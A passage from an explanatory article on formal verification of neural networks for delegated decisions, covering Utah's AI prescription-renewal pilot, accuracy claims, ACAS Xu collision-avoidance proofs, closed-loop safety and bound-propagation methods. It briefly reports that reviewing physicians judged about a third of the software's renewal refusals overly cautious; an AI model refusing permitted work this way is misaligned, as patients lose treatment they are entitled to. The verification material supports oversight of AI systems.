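# Formal guarantees for delegating decisions to AI: output ranges, accuracy, and what verification can prove

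## What a guarantee about a delegated decision says

A formal guarantee about an AI system is an exact statement of how the system will behave, with a mathematical proof of that statement. Guarantees matter most where a system's output takes effect without anyone looking at it first. Formal verification, the practice of producing such proofs, began with hand-written programs. In 1949, Alan Turing proved that a short program for computing factorials was correct, and chip makers now routinely use such proofs. Proofs about neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, came much later. Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) dates the study of one standard example, a network that steers aircraft away from collisions, to 2017.

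### Delegation and reviewed advice

Delegation means letting a system's output take effect without a person judging each case first. In a Utah pilot, Doctronic's software has handled renewals of prescriptions for chronic conditions since January 2026. The list covers 192 drugs, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes three phases. In phase one, a licensed physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Delegation begins in phase two, when a physician reviews each renewal soon after it is issued. In phase three, physicians review only a random sample.

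The software could be identical in all three phases. It gives advice in phase one, but from phase two on it decides, because the patient may have the tablets before a doctor opens the file. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) makes the same distinction in computer security, where a system that recommends a firewall change needs different authority from one that deploys it. Doctronic's Utah pilot was still in phase one after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported in October that Utah had added three more pilots, including one for first prescriptions of acne treatments.

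Signing off on a decision does not always mean exercising judgement, though. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses a 1997 distinction by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide on paper, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information. Utah's reviewing physicians worked from information the AI had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a side effect, the physician might never hear of it, so some of the real authority had arguably moved to the AI before phase two began.

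*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses "delegation" more broadly, to include the transfer of responsibility and accountability. The narrower sense is enough for asking what someone can prove, because a proof about a system's behaviour cannot establish who is accountable for the result.

When nobody judges each case, a rule fixed in advance has to determine what the system may do. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of individual actions. It calls the set of permitted actions a "delegation envelope". The system acts inside the envelope, asks at its edge, and abstains or passes the case to a person outside it. Utah's envelope, set out on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, allows prescription renewals for 30, 60 or 90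 days and excludes new prescriptions, controlled substances and changes of treatment. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) gives theoretical support for this piecemeal approach, arguing that handing over particular types of problem can be rational even where full automation is inadvisable. Whoever approves an envelope still needs some reason, such as a guarantee, to believe that the system will stay inside it and choose well there.

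### A neural network as a fixed function

Nobody can prove anything about a system without an exact description of it. For a neural network that description exists. Albarghouthi defines a network as a graph of simple operations which together compute a function from lists of real numbers to lists of real numbers. A photograph goes in as a list of pixel intensities, and a list of scores comes out, one for each thing the photograph might show. Training consists of adjusting the constants in those operations. When training stops, the constants stay put, and the same input always gives the same output. (Chatbots usually add a random draw when they pick each word, but the scores behind the draw come from a fixed function too.)

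Two operations do most of the work. One multiplies its inputs by constants and adds them up. The other is an activation function, very often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU changes a negative number to 0 and leaves a positive number unchanged, which lets the graph of the network's output bend once. Without ReLUs, the graph could only be a straight line, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

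Two of them make a network small enough to check by hand:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between 0 and 1

Up to x = 0.5, the second unit contributes nothing and f(x) = 2x. Beyond 0.5, both units are active and f(x) = 2x − 4(x − 0.5) = 2 − 2x, so the graph is tent-shaped with its peak at x = 0.5.

| x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

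We can think of x as a sensor reading and f(x) as a dose, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The restriction on x matters because the same formula returns −2 when x = 2, and a dose cannot be negative. Working networks combine far more of the same components, and their behaviour outside the intended inputs is much harder to predict.

### The four parts of a guarantee

A guarantee has four parts: the property claimed, the inputs covered (the input domain), the strength of the claim, and the assumptions behind it. For the tent network, one could guarantee that the output lies between 0 and 1 (the property) for every x from 0 to 1 (the input domain) without exception (the strength), provided that the computer's arithmetic matches the formula and the sensor reports on that scale (the assumptions).

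Guarantees vary in strength. A guarantee may hold for every input in the domain, or with a stated probability, for example for at least 99 in 100 inputs drawn from the same source as the test cases. It may also concern a single output that a person or program has checked before it takes effect.

The assumptions behind a guarantee are the easiest part to forget. Real networks run on the rounded numbers that computers store, but most proofs treat those numbers as exact because, as Albarghouthi explains, machine arithmetic is harder to reason about. Another assumption is that nobody changes the network. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If the tuning alters the constants, it creates a new function, and a proof about the old one no longer applies.

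Another example is the promise "the system is 99% accurate". When Utah announced the renewal pilot, Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's statement that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. The figure comes from a study the company released in July 2025. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the cases were urgent-care telehealth visits, and the system reached the clinician's diagnosis in only four out of five of them. The promise has these four parts:

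| Part | What the 99% figure covers | What it leaves open about renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The system's treatment plan agreed with a clinician's | Whether the shared plan was right, and how serious the mismatches were |
| Inputs | Urgent-care telehealth cases | Renewals of long-term medication |
| Strength | A share of past cases | The rate among future patients, and who falls into the other 1% |
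| Assumptions | None in the headline claim | That new patients resemble the old ones and the system stays the same |

The pilot has since produced figures for renewals themselves. In its first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, or 97% counting cases where only a second physician agreed. They agreed with 69% of the refusals and thought the rest were overly cautious. Agreement on first review was roughly 85% across all decisions. These numbers are also provisional, because the sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic. They do not contradict the 99%, because they measure a different property on different inputs.

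A single percentage also combines errors that differ greatly in seriousness. A needless refusal causes a delay for the patient, while a renewal that should have been refused can cause real harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sensibly requires separate monthly agreement rates for acceptances and denials. Gisolfi's *Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes the general point that a low error rate shows that critical errors are rare, but not what form they take.

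Vagueness about the inputs can invalidate a claim. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as over 98% accurate across all types of text. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company had tuned the underlying model only for academic writing, and the model was right about 53% of the time on other AI-generated text. The FTC's final order forbids Workado from making such claims unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time.

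### Limits on the responses, and accuracy

People who ask for a guarantee before delegating usually want one of two properties, and often want both without distinguishing them. The first is that the output stays within a stated set for every input in the domain. For a network f that outputs a single number, this means L ≤ f(x) ≤ U for fixed numbers L and U. The second is accuracy, which means that for every input x, the output is within a tolerance ε of the right answer g(x), or |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε.

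The tent network shows that a guaranteed output range does not guarantee accuracy. Its output always stays between 0 and 1. Suppose the right dose equals the reading, so g(x) = x. At x = 1 the patient needs the full dose, but the network returns 0. This is the largest error the scale permits, yet the output is within the guaranteed range. Utah's envelope has the same gap, since a 90-day renewal can stay within it even if the patient should have stopped taking the drug.

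An accuracy guarantee also doesn't ensure that the output stays within a limit. Suppose the right dose is 0.95·f(x) and the most the patient can safely take is 0.95. The network's output f(x) is then never more than 0.05 from the right dose, but at x = 0.5 it is 1, which exceeds the safe maximum. An error bound of ε does keep f(x) within ε of the range of right answers. Whether that is enough depends on how far below the limit the right answers stay. If the accuracy claim is only a percentage of right answers, it doesn't restrict the output even this much, because the wrong answers can have any value.

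### Specifications, sound verifiers and tests

Proving either property requires a specification, a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. Albarghouthi writes it as a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output, for example, "if 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, then 0 ≤ f(x) ≤ 1". The acceptable outputs may depend on the input, as in his example of a robot that must not choose "right" when there is an obstacle to its right. An input that meets the precondition but breaks the postcondition is a counterexample, and one counterexample refutes the claim. If the specification for the tent network required f(x) ≤ 0.9, the input 0.5 would be a counterexample.

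Writing a specification can be harder than proving that a program meets it, and Albarghouthi is among the researchers who think it usually is. Turing could compare his program with the mathematical definition of a factorial. Recognising a cat or translating a sentence has no such definition, so full correctness can't be proved for those tasks, however good the proof methods become. This problem affects accuracy more than limits. A rule that a renewal must run for 30, 60 or 90 days can be written without knowing which renewals are right, but an accuracy specification needs g. In Utah, a physician's opinion stands in for g, and physicians differ. In most of the cases where the first reviewer held back a recommended renewal and asked for more information, the second reviewer disagreed with that request.

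A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and tries either to prove that the network meets the specification or to find a counterexample. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. A verifier that always returned "unknown" would be sound but useless. Proving properties soundly is harder because the verifier must account for everything the network could do on the input domain. Verifiers do this by computing bounds for whole sets of inputs at once.

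Running the network on many inputs is no substitute. Suppose an engineer tries the tent network at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and all 101 outputs lie between 0 and 1. Now add three more ReLU units:

s(x) = 1000·ReLU(x − 0.504) − 2000·ReLU(x − 0.505) + 1000·ReLU(x − 0.506)

This term is 0 everywhere except between 0.504 and 0.506, where it forms a spike of height 1. The network f + s therefore gives the same outputs as f on all 101 tests, but at x = 0.505 it returns 1.99, almost twice the limit. Adding more tests shrinks the gaps between them, but a narrower spike can still fit in any gap that remains.

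A computer stores only finitely many numbers, so an engineer could test a network with one input on every value between 0 and 1, of which the common 32-bit format has about a billion. But the number of possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has nearly 1,900 digits, which is far too many to test. Testing can still support the belief, as Gisolfi notes, that a failure nobody has seen in many trials is unlikely after deployment. That is a claim about probability, and how many trials it takes is a statistical question.

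The choice of guarantee depends on what the person delegating needs to know. A limit on the system's responses bounds the worst it could do on the specified inputs, judged by the output alone. Bounding how wrong it could be about a particular case takes an accuracy guarantee, which requires an agreed account of the right answer. A proof for every input establishes whether a failure can happen at all under the stated assumptions, while a probability indicates how often to expect one. A check on a single output establishes only whether that output may be used.

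## Limits on the range of responses

A fixed range sets the same limits for every input. The limits of an input-dependent range vary with the input, so a dose of 0.8 may be acceptable at one sensor reading but not at another. A state limit applies to the effects of responses over many decisions, such as how much of a drug builds up in a patient's blood. Each guarantee is stronger than the one before it and harder to prove.

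| Claim | What it states |
|---|---|
| Fixed range | L ≤ f(x) ≤ U for every input x in the domain |
| Input-dependent range | L(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ U(x) for every input x in the domain |
| State limit | From any allowed starting state, the system never enters an unsafe state, however many decisions the network takes |

### Clipping

Anyone can guarantee a fixed range without knowing anything about the network. Clipping replaces every output below a lower limit l with l, and every output above an upper limit u with u:

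clip(y) = min(u, max(l, y))

The clipped result lies between l and u whatever the network returns. The tent network with the added spike reached 1.99 at x = 0.505, and clipping that output to [0, 1] gives 1. An engineer can build the clip into the network, because l + ReLU(y − l) − ReLU(y − u) computes the same value. Other systems have a fixed range because they choose from a fixed list of options, as Utah's renewal software does when it sets the length of a prescription.

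A fixed range easily excludes absurd responses, but wrong responses can still fall inside it. For example, when an AI sets doses, the range must include the highest dose any patient needs. If one patient needs a dose of 1, the range also permits a dose of 1 for a patient who needs none.

Clipping can also hide a fault. If a broken sensor sends the tent network a reading of 2, the network returns −2, a negative dose that any pharmacist would notice. After clipping, the dose is 0, which looks like an ordinary decision to withhold the drug. Engineers who clip the output should therefore also record its raw value.

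Clipping each output separately fails when a rule ties several outputs together. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the test problems in an annual contest between verifiers, including a set on networks that predict how to run a power grid. Clipping could keep each generator between its minimum and maximum output. But power must also balance at every junction of the grid, and reducing one generator's output can upset that balance. Each generator's acceptable output therefore depends on the demand and on the other generators.

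### Ranges that depend on the input

An allowed output range can depend on the input, as in "if the reading is low, the dose is zero". If "low" means x ≤ 0.1, the tent network violates this rule because f(0.1) = 0.2, even though 0.2 is well inside the fixed range. The network satisfies "if x ≤ 0.25, then f(x) ≤ 0.5", since f(x) = 2x for those inputs.

The best-known real examples come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers stored the best advisory for each situation in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of an early prototype of these networks with a verifier they built.

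Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict" (no turn is needed), weak turns left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong turns left or right at 3 degrees per second. The previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine options) determine which of the 45 networks the system uses.

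The menu of five advisories already gives a fixed range. The ten properties go further and restrict which advisory may win in particular situations. Two of them read as follows, with angles in radians:

| | Property 3: intruder head-on | Property 8: large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1,500 to 1,800 feet | 0 to 60,760 feet |
| Direction of intruder | Within 0.06 of straight ahead | −3.14 to −2.36 (behind, to the right) |
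| Intruder's heading relative to own | At least 3.10 (almost opposite) | Within 0.1 of the same heading |
| Own speed | At least 980 feet per second | 600 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | At least 960 feet per second | 600 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Requirement | "Clear of conflict" does not win | "Weak left" or "clear of conflict" wins |
| Result | Proved on all 42 networks tested | Refuted on the one network tested |

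Katz and colleagues examined 171 network-property pairs across all ten properties. They proved that the property held for 130 pairs, refuted it for 36 and ran out of time on 5. The counterexample to property 8 showed a real discrepancy between the network and the original table that simulations had also revealed. The other 35 refutations all concerned one rule, that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The networks broke this rule because they are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. The researchers concluded that this behaviour was acceptable, so the fault lay in the specification.

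Each property also covers very little of the input space. By volume, property 3 applies to about one part in 40 million of the inputs the networks are meant to handle. Volume is a crude measure, since near-collisions matter more than distant traffic, but a proof of property 3 does not cover an intruder at 1,900 feet. Satisfying one rule also does not make a network likely to satisfy a similar one. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) reports a check of a different collision-avoidance network, made by Boeing. The network always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction at less than 2,750 metres, but not always from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

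With five inputs, an engineer can write such rules by hand. The networks that Collins Aerospace built to estimate the remaining useful life of aircraft parts have between 400 and 800. Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, describe the estimator, which predicts how long a component such as a bearing will last. Its input is a series of sensor readings over time. The contest includes three versions of the network and 62 verification problems, which fall into three groups:

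- An "if-then" property requires the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the readings lie in stated ranges.
- A monotonicity property shifts readings in one direction, by 5% to 20%, and requires the estimate to respond in the right direction. More wear should not lengthen the predicted life.
- A robustness property alters between 2 and 16 of the inputs, by 5% to 40%, and requires the estimate to stay close to its original value.

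Monotonicity and robustness requirements compare two outputs, but fixing one of the inputs turns them into limits on the range of the other output. If x₀ is a set of readings from the test data, then f(x₀) is a known number, and the requirement that more wear must not lengthen the predicted life becomes f(x) ≤ f(x₀) for every x in a region of more worn readings. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) uses this reduction to replace requirements on all inputs with local ones around the test points, then combines proof with a simulation-based search for counterexamples. It leaves open how closely the local properties approximate the global ones. Readings from a bearing that wears in a way the test data never captured may fall outside every region checked.

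The same estimator was the test case for ForMuLA, a study by Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published in April 2023. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, formal methods and statistical techniques produced concrete evidence about the estimator's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. EASA also concluded that the tools had to scale better before they could be used more widely for machine learning. The study is modest evidence for delegation, because the estimates are used for maintenance planning on the ground, where a person has time to question them. A network that always predicted 1,000 hours would also pass every robustness test and every monotonicity test that only rules out changes in the wrong direction, so only the if-then properties could detect the fault.

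### From single responses to states

Suppose a network moves a cart along a line. Its response a is always between −1 and 1, and the cart moves from its current position p to p + a. The safe zone is |p| ≤ 5. If the cart starts at 0 and the network responds with +1 six times, the cart reaches 6, outside the safe zone, although every response was within its limits. Tighter limits only delay this. With responses between −0.1 and 0.1, the cart can still leave the safe zone in 51 steps.

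ACAS Xu has the same gap. In property 3, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves an aircraft about 22 feet sideways. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) counts two aircraft at the same altitude as unsafe when they are less than 500 feet apart. All 42 proofs are correct, but they establish that the networks output a turn when it is too late for turning to help aircraft at the same altitude.

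A state limit therefore needs a model of how the world reacts to each response. The network and the world together form a closed loop, in which each response changes the state and the new state becomes the next input. If g(x) is the state that follows x, the reachable set grows step by step:

R₀ = the allowed starting states, and Rₜ₊₁ = all states g(x) with x in Rₜ

If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states, the system is safe for all the steps the sets cover. Suppose the cart's network computes a(p) = −p/5, which pulls the cart back towards 0. The next position is then 0.8p, so a cart anywhere in [−5, 5] moves to somewhere in [−4, 4].

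Computing these sets exactly is usually impossible for realistic systems. As *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains, verifiers instead compute a larger set that is certain to contain every state the system can reach. The excess can cause false alarms. For the cart, a crude method would add the range of p, [−5, 5], to the range of a, [−1, 1], and get [−6, 6] for p + a, which overlaps the unsafe zone. This ignores that a is negative whenever p is positive. Better methods track such relationships, but some excess remains and grows with each step.

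The calculation can also run backwards, from the unsafe states to every state that could lead to them. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) points out that the forward version is suitable when the worst-case starting point is known, while the backward version identifies the states from which safety is guaranteed.

### Guarantees with no time limit

A proof can cover unlimited time by showing that the system never leaves a particular set of states. Such a set is forward invariant, meaning that whenever the current state is in the set, so is the next one. It is enough to check a single step from every state in the set, because a system that starts inside is still inside after one step, therefore after two, and so on.

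For the cart, the safe zone is forward invariant exactly when −5 − p ≤ a(p) ≤ 5 − p for every p from −5 to 5. At p = 4.5, for example, the response may be at most 0.5. The limit on the state thus becomes a range for the response that depends on the input, and a verifier can check this range on the network alone.

The safe zone is usually too large to be invariant. Suppose the cart has momentum, so that each response changes its speed by at most 1 and its position changes by its current speed. A cart at position 3 with speed 2 is inside the safe zone, but even with full braking it moves to 5 with speed 1, and then to 6, which is outside. The invariant set therefore has to exclude that starting state. Finding a set that excludes enough states, but not too many, is often the hard part.

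A Lyapunov function can supply a forward invariant set. It is a function V of the state that equals zero at a target state, is positive everywhere else and decreases at every step. The states with V below some level c then form such a set, and the system also settles towards the target. For the cart without momentum, V(p) = p² works because its next value is 0.64p².

A verifier can confirm the decrease in V only inside some region X, and a single step might leave X. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) prevents this by choosing c below the smallest value of V among the states outside X that one step could reach. A step from inside the set lowers V, so V stays below c and the step can't land on any of those states.

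The guarantee covers only systems that start inside the set, so the set's size matters. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) trained controllers together with their Lyapunov functions and obtained regions 5 to 150,000 times larger by volume than earlier methods did. Its checks ran 40 to 10,000 times faster than a traditional solver. But Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) show in *Hyperlyve* that checking Lyapunov functions built from ReLUs is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

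The model of the world is the other weak point. In one problem set in the 2026 contest, verifiers must prove that a controller stabilises a small drone. To keep the mathematics simple, the problem set replaces the drone's physics with a network trained to imitate it. Any proof is therefore about the network's behaviour, and someone still has to show that the real drone behaves closely enough like the network.

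### Closed-loop results for aircraft and antibiotics

Bak and Tran tested whether the ACAS Xu networks prevent collisions. They made the task easy for the system by assuming perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They rounded the positions, headings and speeds to a grid before passing them to the networks, so they could cover every case by running the networks on a finite number of inputs.

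They then worked backwards from every unsafe state. They computed the states one second earlier and kept those in which the network would have issued the advisory that led to the unsafe state. They repeated this step from the states they kept until no earlier states remained, which would prove the rounded system safe, or until they reached a state with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where an encounter begins. When a proof failed, they made the grid finer.

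The search found collisions. They also occurred without rounding, when the system used the original networks on which Katz and colleagues had proved most of their properties. Bak and Tran could prove the rounded system safe only under stricter assumptions about the aircraft's own speed. Their result concerns an early prototype and doesn't show that the table the networks were meant to replace is unsafe. It does show that proving a list of input-dependent ranges may establish little about whether a system achieves its purpose. A failed proof can still be useful. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses failures to work out which corrections a controller needs, builds them in and verifies the new controller.

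*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) proves a state limit that holds for any number of doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. Too much vancomycin damages the kidneys, and too little fails to cure the infection. The network chooses a dose every 12 hours based on the drug concentration in the blood, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The specification covers patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kilograms and whose temperature starts between 36.5 and 40 °C.

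The proof requires every dose to satisfy one inequality:

c + K·f(c) ≤ C_safe

Here c is the current concentration, f(c) is the dose and C_safe is the highest safe concentration. K is the peak rise in concentration per unit of dose, which depends on how fast the patient absorbs and eliminates the drug and on the volume it spreads through. The inequality is conservative because it assumes that none of the drug already in the blood disappears before the new dose peaks. If the limit is 20 units and the concentration is 15, the new dose may add at most 5. The concentration then stays at or below the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies, provided the doses are far enough apart for each one to peak before the next.

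The argument is the same as for the cart, with the drug level in place of the cart's position. Sirman and colleagues divided the proof between two programs. A neural network verifier checks that the network satisfies the inequality, and a proof assistant, which checks mathematical arguments step by step, confirms that an overdose can never occur if the inequality holds.

The guarantee does not rule out underdosing. A network that never gave any vancomycin would satisfy it, even though the patient might die of the infection. The model treats the body as a single well-mixed container and the drug as a swallowed dose, whereas hospitals give vancomycin for severe infections through a vein. It was deliberately simplified to make the proof manageable. Before anyone delegates real dosing on this basis, they would need to repeat the proof with a better model and show that the concentration readings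 are reliable.

### Responses with no natural scale

Text has no equivalent of a numeric range such as 0 to 1. Some fixed limits, such as a maximum length, are easy to guarantee, but an unacceptable reply can't be clipped to the nearest acceptable one, as a number can. For example, a 22-character limit would cut "Take two tablets a day unless you are pregnant" to "Take two tablets a day", which loses the warning. Restricting a chatbot to a menu of approved replies avoids this problem but removes most of what makes it useful.

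People mainly want limits on what a response means, such as "never give harmful medical advice", but nobody can write down the exact set of harmful sentences. One can instead train a second network to score sentences for harm and require the score to stay within a low numerical range. The guarantee then covers only the score, so its value depends on how accurately the network scores harm.

Verifiers can prove some properties of such scoring networks. The safeNLP problem set, which Ladner and colleagues describe, contains two small networks, one of which recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which is treated as a point in space. The designers reworded each question in several ways and drew the smallest box that contains the resulting points. The verifier must then prove that the network classifies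 every point in the box correctly. Such a proof supports a rule such as "if the user asks, disclose", but it does not cover rewordings that land outside the box or the language model that produces the numbers.

State limits are harder still, because a series of individually harmless replies can be harmful together, and no equation describes what a reader will do next. They are easier to enforce when the text triggers actions in a system with exact rules. Suppose an AI agent may spend up to £50 per purchase from a budget of £400. With only the per-purchase limit, it could overspend on the ninth purchase. A rule that no payment may exceed the remaining budget makes "total spending is at most £400" forward invariant, whatever the agent writes.

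## How a bound on the output is proved

The tent network, f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5), is a convenient test for methods that bound a network's output over a whole set of inputs. For x between 0 and 1, its output range is exactly [0, 1], so any wider bound is due to imprecision in the method.

### Interval propagation

Interval propagation replaces every number in the calculation with its lowest and highest possible values:

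| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(x) | 0 | 1 |
| 2·ReLU(x) | 0 | 2 |
| x − 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| −4·ReLU(x − 0.5) | −2 | 0 |
| f(x) | −2 | 2 |

The resulting output bound, [−2, 2], is valid but four times as wide as the true range. If the specification required the dose never to exceed 1.5, this calculation could not prove that the requirement is met, even though it is.

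All of the looseness comes from the last step, because interval addition uses only the range of each term and ignores that both units receive the same x. For the sum to reach 2, the first term must be at its highest, which requires x = 1, and the second must be 0, which requires x to be at most 0.5, so no single x can produce it. Similarly, −2 would require x to be 0 for one unit and 1 for the other.

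Engineers cannot always avoid the problem by choosing a network's constants carefully. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, considered a task with just three points. The output must be negative at −2, positive at 0 and negative at 2, and each sign must hold for all inputs less than 1 away from its point. ReLU networks that do this exist, but interval propagation cannot prove that any of them does, whatever their size or shape.

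The reason is that the output has to cross zero at −1 and again at 1. Mirman and colleagues proved that when a network gives the same output at two inputs, interval propagation on some narrower interval strictly between them still gives a bound that includes that output. Some interval inside (−1, 1) therefore gets a bound that includes 0, even though the network is positive there. The same thing happens with the tent network, whose output is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1. For inputs between 1/3 and 2/3, its output is never below 2/3, but interval propagation gives [0, 4/3].

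The limit is stricter for networks with a single layer of ReLUs. Suppose the output must alternate in sign across nine points spaced 2 apart, and each sign has to hold only within 0.5 of its point. Mirman and colleagues showed that interval arithmetic cannot prove this for any such network.

These theorems assume that the verifier passes each interval through the network whole. If it instead splits [1/3, 2/3] in half, it gets the bounds [2/3, 1] and [1/3, 4/3], which prove that the tent network is positive on that interval. The two remedies are therefore to split the inputs and to track how each quantity depends on x.

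### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation bounds each quantity by straight-line functions of x instead of fixed numbers. A weighted sum of lines is another line, so only the bends in the ReLUs need approximating.

In the tent network, the first unit is always on for x between 0 and 1, so ReLU(x) is simply x. The second unit's input runs from −0.5 to 0.5, so the unit may be on or off. Such a unit is called unstable. A verifier encloses it between two lines:

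α(x − 0.5) ≤ ReLU(x − 0.5) ≤ 0.5x, for any α between 0 and 1

When a ReLU's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, two lines bound its output, so that αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph between l and u, and the lower line passes through the bend at z = 0 with slope α.

Since f multiplies this unit by −4, the upper line gives the lower bound on f:

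f(x) ≥ 2x − 4·(0.5x) = 0

This is exactly right. The lower line gives the upper bound:

f(x) ≤ 2x − 4α(x − 0.5) = (2 − 4α)x + 2α

A straight line is highest at one of its ends, so the bound is the larger of the line's values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 2α and 2 − 2α respectively.

| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on f | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

At α = 0.5 the terms in x cancel and the bound is exactly 1, so the verifier has proved the true range.

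A larger network has a separate α for every unstable ReLU, and nobody can find the best values by hand. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) adjusts them by gradient steps, the technique also used to train networks. Each step calculates how the bound responds to a small change in each α, then moves every α in the direction that tightens the bound. The method is called α-CROWN, after the earlier CROWN, which set the slopes by a fixed rule. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any point and the proof will still be sound.

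With several layers, the verifier works backwards from the output. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs, replaces each ReLU with the appropriate line, and writes that ReLU's input as a weighted sum of the previous layer's ReLUs. It repeats these steps until only the network's inputs remain. If each input has its own lower and upper limit, the verifier can find the highest value of the resulting linear function by setting each input with a positive coefficient to its upper limit and the others to their lower limits.

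The lines for each ReLU depend on l and u, the limits on its input. The verifier finds these by treating that input as if it were the network's output and running the same calculation on the earlier layers. If l and u are fixed, the best choice of α gives the same bound as linear programming, a standard method for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. But by changing the slopes in early layers, α-CROWN can also tighten l and u in later ones, which stay constant in the linear program. Xu and colleagues found that their bounds could therefore be tighter than those from a linear program, and much faster to compute.

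### Zonotopes and star sets

Albarghouthi groups intervals, zonotopes and polyhedra as "abstraction-based" methods, which replace an infinite set of values with a simple shape. A zonotope describes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared variables that range from −1 to 1. For the tent network, x = 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is such a variable. The unstable unit lies in the band 0.125 + 0.25e + 0.125d, where d is a second variable that covers the approximation error. In the sum for f, the terms in e cancel, which leaves 0.5 − 0.5d, a quantity between 0 and 1. Intervals don't allow this cancellation because they don't record that x and the unit both depend on e.

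A star set also uses a centre and shared variables, but it allows any linear constraints on those variables. A verifier can therefore split a star in two at the bend of a ReLU and track both parts exactly. The number of stars can double at every unstable ReLU, so the verifier may instead enclose both parts in one larger star, which can make the bound somewhat looser.

### When a bound settles nothing

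The tent network is an easy case for linear relaxation because it has only one unstable ReLU. Adding a spike at x = 0.505 gives the network f + s, which has four unstable ReLUs and a true maximum of 1.99. With the best possible slopes, linear relaxation proves only that this network's output is at most 500.94.

This bound is sound, but it can neither refute the false claim that the output stays below 1 nor prove the true claim that it stays below 2, so the verifier has to return "unknown" for both. Rossetti's blog post *Formal Verification for Safe Intelligence* (2026) stresses this difference between failing to certify a property and finding that it is false.

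Given enough time, a complete verifier settles every question it is given. Interval propagation and linear relaxation are incomplete on their own, because they leave some questions open however long they run. Completeness does not guarantee an answer within any particular time. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that a complete verifier with a time limit also leaves some questions open, but users can settle more of them by extending the limit.

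### Branch and bound

The usual way to make a verifier complete is branch and bound, which divides a problem into cases and bounds each case separately. Suppose the verifier had kept α at 0 for the tent network, with an upper bound of 2. It can split the unstable unit into two cases:

- If x ≤ 0.5, the second unit is off and f(x) = 2x, which lies between 0 and 1.
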